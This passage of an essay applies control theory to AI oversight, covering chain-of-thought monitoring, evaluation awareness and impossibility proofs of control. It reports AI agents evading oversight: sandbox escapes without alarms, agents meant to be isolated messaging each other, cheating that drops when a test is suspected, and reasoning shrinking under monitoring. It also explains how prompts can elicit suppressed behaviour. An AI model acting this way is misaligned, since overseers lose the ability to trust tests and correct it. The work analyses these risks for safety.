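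A proof that the mail agent has Kalman's property for anyone who sees its full context doesn't ensure that the context is logged. If the program deletes each conversation when it ends, nobody can investigate a complaint the next day. Somebody also has to read the log, as the false police tip that went unnoticed for months shows. Monitors also have to be switched on. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI said its monitoring system would probably have caught its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if it had been running.

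The proof also doesn't make the activations intelligible. The manager could recompute every activation exactly from the text and the weights without knowing what any of them meant.

It doesn't let her understand the agent's plans either. Reading a context of 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, takes about five hours at 250 words a minute, but the mail server holds each message for only one minute. A faster reader would know the state but would still have to predict what the model will do with it.

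Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which makes prediction easier. This text, called the chain of thought, is part of the context, so in Liu and colleagues' terms it is as observable as everything else. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for it to be useful to a monitor:

1. The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex tasks.
2. People can read it.
3. It reflects the computation that the model actually performed.
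4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
5. Reading the reasoning reveals more than watching the actions alone.

An agent can have Kalman's property and still fail most of these. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. If Astra passes only tokens from one step to the next, its state is no more hidden than before, but a monitor that reads the text gets an answer with no explanation.

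*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring failed even on tasks the models couldn't do without writing out their reasoning, though it studied only harmless behaviour in models with at most 31 billion weights. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three kinds of failure: the text omits the relevant information, the text contains it in a form nobody can follow, or the text is clear but the monitor still misjudges it. Its results are more encouraging than most, because training a model specifically to be monitorable did make it easier to monitor. It isn't yet known whether the improvement survives further training or deliberate evasion.

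A proof of observability can also rest on a definition of the state that leaves something out. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Each agent's own context was not its complete state, because what it did next could also depend on what the others had posted. A theorem about isolated agents would not have applied to these agents, even if it had been proved correctly.

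### Seeing is not control

Duality links the rank tests for controllability and observability, but it doesn't imply that people gain control over an AI system as they learn more about its internal state. Even for linear systems, the theorem only equates a system's observability with the controllability of its dual, which nobody has to have built. If an engineer disconnected every input from an observable system, it would still pass the observability test but could no longer be controlled.

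At the firm, a trainee with read-only access can read everything the mail agent writes but can't stop it, while an electrician who has never read a message can cut the power. UK AISI separates the need to know that a system does what people intend from the need to be able to intervene when it doesn't.

Liu and colleagues found that each hidden prompt in their experiments corresponded to its own internal trajectory, so a provider could choose among internal states that looked identical to the user. They add that this doesn't make the model controllable, since hidden prompts may not reach every internal state. Publishing the hidden prompt would let the user see what the provider had set, but the user still couldn't change it.

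A model's control over its own written reasoning, however, makes its state harder to see. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can both increase this control. The researchers treat this control and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning as imperfect signs of how hard a model is to monitor. They expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

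### The separation principle

Engineers can rarely measure the whole state. The feedback rule for the cart uses both position and velocity, but the cart may have only a position sensor. Engineers therefore add an estimator, a program that keeps a running guess at the state. At each step it predicts the next state from its current guess and the push, then corrects the prediction using the difference between the sensor's reading and the predicted position. The controller applies its rule to this guess as if it were the true state.

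Under the separation principle, engineers can design the estimator and the controller for a known linear system independently, and the two will work together. For the cart, a suitable estimator takes the gap, meaning the measured position minus the guessed one, and adds twice that gap to the predicted position and the gap itself to the predicted velocity. If the guess is too low by a in position and b in velocity, one step later it is too low by b − a in both, and after another step it is exact. The controller can't make the guess worse, because the estimator receives each push and adds it to the guessed velocity, just as the push adds to the cart's real velocity.

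Here the cart starts at position 3 with velocity 2, but the estimator's values for both are 0. The controller uses the earlier rule, "push by 5, minus the position, minus twice the velocity".

| Step | True position, velocity | Guessed position, velocity | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 5, 7 | 6, 8 | −17 |
| 2 | 12, −10 | 12, −10 | 13 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 0 |

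The early pushes are poor because they are based on poor guesses, but the guess is right from step 2, and two steps later the cart is at rest at 5. A stronger version of the principle covers random disturbances and noisy sensors. If the noise follows a bell curve and the quantity to be minimized is a sum of squares, designing the best estimator and the best controller separately gives the best possible combination.

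All this assumes that taking a measurement doesn't affect the cart. Suppose each sensor reading adds 1 to the cart's velocity, and the engineers don't know. The estimator's guess then stays too low by 1 in position and 2 in velocity, and the controller brings the cart to rest at 11 instead of 5. If the engineers do know, they can add the effect to the estimator's prediction and subtract it from each push, and the cart stops at 5 again. So the principle can still hold when measurement affects the system, as long as the engineers know how large the effect is.

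### Agents that suspect a test

For AI agents, that effect is mostly unknown. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and could believe it without behaving differently. But if its behaviour does change, test results may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

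Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2 per cent of runs when it thinks it is being tested and in 20 per cent otherwise. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the testers will measure a rate of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 per cent. If it mistakes real work for a test one time in ten, the rate in real use will be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.2 per cent. An agent that broke the rule in 3.8 per cent of runs everywhere would get the same test result, so tests of this kind could not distinguish the two, however many were run.

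One way to measure the effect is to watch the agent throughout and vary what it believes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post that its author calls very tentative, added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. On a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. An estimate of the effect for one model may therefore be useless for its successor.

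The effect can also go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This may explain the Fable result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

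Monitoring a model can degrade the measurement as well as the behaviour. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present, according to 凤凰网科技. Training can do lasting damage to the measurement. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to hide a bad intention instead of dropping it. The separation principle fails badly here because it requires that the controller's actions not affect the estimator's error, and the controller is in effect altering the sensor.

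Monitors that check only actions avoid this problem but have others. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, in simulated sandboxes, which are environments meant to confine an agent. In the weakest sandbox, the model escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some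 of the properties are weakening faster than they expected.

The separation principle remains useful mostly as a way to divide the work. One team can write the monitor while another builds the stop button. But they can't test the monitor's reliability once and assume it will hold after the agent learns what happens when the monitor raises an alarm.

The problem would largely disappear for an agent that behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activations during audits, and in 43 per cent of transcripts a judging model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no indication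 of how large the changes were, or whether they made the model look better or worse. An overseer would need that information to correct for the effect, as the engineers corrected for the sensor's nudge.

Some controls don't require an estimate of the agent's state. For example, the one-minute hold delays every message from the mail agent, whatever the agent believes about who is watching. But deciding which messages to cancel during that minute does require an estimate of the agent's state.

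## What proofs of uncontrollability establish

If a program could always tell which of the mail agent's messages were harmful, it could cancel those during the one-minute hold and let the rest through. Computer scientists have proved that no program can correctly determine, for every piece of software, whether it will cause harm. Some writers cite this proof, among others, as evidence that people won't be able to control advanced AI.

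"Uncontrollable" means something different in each of these proofs. A linear system that fails Kalman's rank test is uncontrollable but may be harmless, like the two rooms that share a valve. Bhargava and colleagues' bound on self-attention identifies outputs that short prompts can't produce, a limit that developers would welcome if those outputs were harmful. Neither result implies that people can't switch the system off.

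### Prompting a model into unlikely behaviour

Training often makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can make such behaviour likely.

They give each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and assume that the model's probabilities for text are a mixture:

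P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The model generates text as if one of two authors had been picked at random to write all of it. The text so far is evidence about which author is writing, and the model's next sentence reflects the updated odds. The prompt is part of that text, so a prompt typical of the bad author makes the model continue as the bad author would.

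Suppose α is one in a million, and a user supplies sentences that are each 100 times as likely to come from the bad author as from the good one. The odds against the bad author start at a million to one and fall to 10,000 to one after one sentence and 100 to one after two. The odds are even after three sentences, and after four they are 100 to one in the bad author's favour.

In general, a prompt of

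(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences is enough to bring the average score of the next sentence below γ + ε. Here γ is a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds, and β measures how strongly each sentence points to the bad component (about 4.6 in the example). With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.8, or four sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.5 sentences. If the developer generates 100 replies and shows the user only the best one, that adds one more.

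To test this, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. Prompts sampled from the copy made the original model disagreeable after roughly three sentences, close to the predicted length. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times as high for the original model as for a version without safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

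Any model's probabilities can be split into a mixture, for example by the source of its training text. The demanding assumptions are that the bad component stays bad under every prompt, and that its text remains distinguishable from the good component's however long the text gets. A model trained to expect rude users and answer them politely might not meet the second assumption, because a rude prompt would be little evidence for the bad component.

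The theorem may not apply to a behaviour even if the behaviour always has some probability. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and makes one sentence in a hundred rude, at random. No prompt can make rudeness more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because this model has no component of fixed weight that stays mostly rude. As a stretch of mostly rude text gets longer, the probability that the model writes it eventually falls below any given α.

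Where the assumptions hold, users can reach outputs that the developer meant to exclude. This makes the model highly controllable by its users, but it also means the developer has failed to control what they can get from it. A cap on prompt length might help, but the formula gives only a sufficient length, so shorter prompts may also work. The theorem concerns the text that a model with fixed weights writes, so it doesn't rule out stopping the system by other means. For example, the mail server can still discard that text.

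### No program can recognise every harmful program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) relies on Alan Turing's theorem that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted, so the predictor would be wrong.

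Their proof has five steps:

1. Assume that there is a checker that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly, in finite time, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes.
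5. This would work for every T and I, which contradicts Turing's theorem, so the checker can't exist.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input. They call the machine containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the checker that cannot exist.

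The proof depends on the requirement that containment let the machine act when it would do no harm. Without that requirement, blocking everything would count as containment. The proof doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence, and it applies equally to the programs people run on ordinary computers. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't support that doubt.

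Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that if a rule forbids some action, watching will eventually catch every program that breaks it, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every program that keeps it. For example, the mail agent might write a script that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and leaks the customer list if it finds one. The script is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A rule that every customer must eventually get an answer is harder to check, because checkable evidence can identify neither all the programs that keep it nor all those that break it.

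Control doesn't always require prediction. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room warm without predicting when someone will open a window. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* derives unpredictable behaviour in sufficiently expressive AI systems from Turing's theorem and Gödel's work on unprovable statements, but unpredictability alone doesn't show that people can't control these systems.

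### Checking a restricted class

Turing's theorem doesn't rule out a procedure that answers correctly for some programs, as *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes. A checker can answer "don't know", and the firm can refuse to run any program the checker doesn't clear. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for extending the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

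*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI from parts with proven properties, instead of inspecting arbitrary systems afterwards. One pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it takes a fixed number of operations, so someone could in principle test every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to test.

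Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that judges each output and replaces a bad one with something harmless. An agent that runs its model in a loop might never finish, so it also needs a limit on the number of steps. They acknowledge that a system guaranteed to finish can be checked for alignment but isn't necessarily aligned, and that the main difficulty is defining the judge. For the mail agent, someone would have to specify exactly which refund promises are wrong.

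In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that checking one finite system doesn't cover what that system becomes after it modifies itself. No procedure can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether its next version will still be safe. The paper concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

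That seems too strong for many rules a firm might want. The firm could replace its email-drafting model every week and still prove, from the mail server's code alone, that no message leaves without approval. The proof would hold as long as no update could alter the server. Gumbau Mezquita says such shields sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, but a firm that only wants its mail answered could easily accept that.

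### Cutting a program off

An operating system can enforce a 60-second time limit on every process without predicting what any of them will do. Turing's theorem is about predicting whether a program will finish by itself, not about whether someone can stop it.

A time limit also makes it possible to check for harm, by running the program in a sandbox for the full 60 seconds. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong. In a simulation, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them. The one that ran each program for the whole limit was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

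Ordinary programs are easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent of which performed a forbidden action. Running the programs for 128 steps caught every known case. This result is only partly reassuring for AI agents, which might write programs to get past the checker.

Even a time limit that works perfectly doesn't prevent harm before the deadline. An agent that sends a message every three seconds can send 20 in a minute. The limit also doesn't undo lasting effects, such as a deleted file or a copy started on another computer. If the firm restarts the agent every minute and lets it keep its notes, the agent can carry a plan from one run to the next.

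Another option is to block the harmful action when the program attempts it. This would work against the program in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, where the harm is a single labelled instruction, but real harm is rarely labelled. An email, for example, may be harmful only because of what the recipient does after reading it.

### Yampolskiy's case against full control

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that humanity can't remain fully and safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. The paper distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

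| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet |
| Delegated | Stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for the passenger |

A system under explicit control carries out every order, including bad ones. Under delegated control, it can avoid the results of bad orders, but only because people no longer decide what it does. Implicit and aligned control give up some safety and some control. A system that can disregard a mistaken order can also disregard a correct one, and users much less capable than the system may not be able to tell which it has done.

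This argument is valid if full control means that every order takes effect and full safety means that no harm results. People sometimes give harmful orders, so no system can provide both. But the same is true of an ordinary car, which lets its driver steer into a wall. The argument also leaves open whether a system can safely obey a particular order every time. A system that can always reach a safe state can always obey "stop" without loss of safety. The mail agent comes close to this, whereas the car on the motorway first has to find somewhere to stop.

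Yampolskiy also offers a paradox. If someone orders an explicitly controlled AI to "Disobey!", it can't obey without disobeying. This proves that no agent can carry out every order that language can express. The paradox doesn't arise if the only available orders are "pause" and "resume".

Yampolskiy also argues that if malicious people can't control an AI, everyone else loses control of it too. This overlooks authorisation, since a password can keep strangers out while leaving a manager in control. The argument is stronger when the malicious person has the password. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that Yampolskiy co-wrote, acknowledges that controlling a system's outputs isn't enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves.

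Yampolskiy also relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property of what programs compute, provided some programs have it and others don't. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others reply that developers can design a particular AI to be safe and needn't verify an arbitrary one. Yampolskiy answers that safety researchers are unlikely to build the first general AI. From conference attendance, he estimates that about 1 per cent of AI researchers work on safety, which would give them only a 9 per cent chance even if they were ten times as productive as the rest. But this is a forecast about who will build the system, and Rice's theorem doesn't show that verifying that one system is impossible, though it may be very hard if the system was designed without safety in mind.

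Yampolskiy concedes that partial control may be possible, but holds that partial safety is worthless when humanity's survival is at stake. Small risks do accumulate, and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing control each year comes to nearly 10 per cent over a century. Whether that risk is acceptable is a serious question, but an impossibility theorem can't settle it.

### How much variety an off switch needs

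Yampolskiy also finds support in cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable possibilities in a set. His law of requisite variety gives the minimum variety a regulator needs.

Suppose the weather lowers a room's temperature from 20 degrees by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees. A heater with six settings, adding 0 to 5 degrees, can always restore it to 20. A heater that can add only 0 or 3 degrees can keep the room at 18, 19 or 20, but no rule for choosing between the two settings can leave fewer than three possible temperatures. In general, N possible disturbances and M possible responses leave at least N/M possible outcomes, provided that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any single response.

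Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence needs enormous variety to deal with the world, and that nobody can limit its creative output without taking that variety away. Yampolskiy also argues that people would have to model such a system to control it, and that they can't. This second argument relies on a theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). The *Law of Regulatory Models* entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, presents the theorem as a stronger version of Ashby's law.

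Conant and Ashby assume that events in the system occur with fixed probabilities, and that each event and the regulator's response jointly determine an outcome. The best regulator minimises the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how varied they are. Suppose such a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same event, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards one of the responses would then lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been the best. All its responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. The simplest best regulator has one fixed response to each event, which is what they mean by a model of the system.

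An off switch satisfies both results with little variety and no understanding. When the manager cuts the power to the mail agent and its server, outgoing mail stops, whatever the agent was drafting. Different states lead to the same outcome, so the proviso in Ashby's law doesn't hold and a single response is enough. In Conant and Ashby's result, the regulator's fixed response can also be the same for every event. "Always off" gives an entropy of zero, the best possible score, but a model with only one value contains no information about the agent. A low score doesn't imply safety, since a regulator that always produced the same disaster would also score zero.

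Yampolskiy quotes a related result by Touchette and Lloyd. Each bit of information a controller has about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could with no information. Switching everything off, for example, reduces entropy without requiring any information.

Stopping an agent selectively is harder than shutting it down. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 kinds of message, of which 50 are harmful. Choosing the ideal reply to each kind might take 1,000 different responses. Cancelling only the harmful messages takes two responses, "cancel" and "deliver", but a person or system must still sort the 1,000 kinds correctly. People who could easily shut an AI down may therefore be unable to regulate its work in detail. Deciding when to shut it down is between the two in difficulty.

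Stopping an agent that can move between computers also takes more variety, because each computer needs its own response unless a single switch cuts them all off. That switch isn't enough if the agent can copy itself to a computer outside the office.
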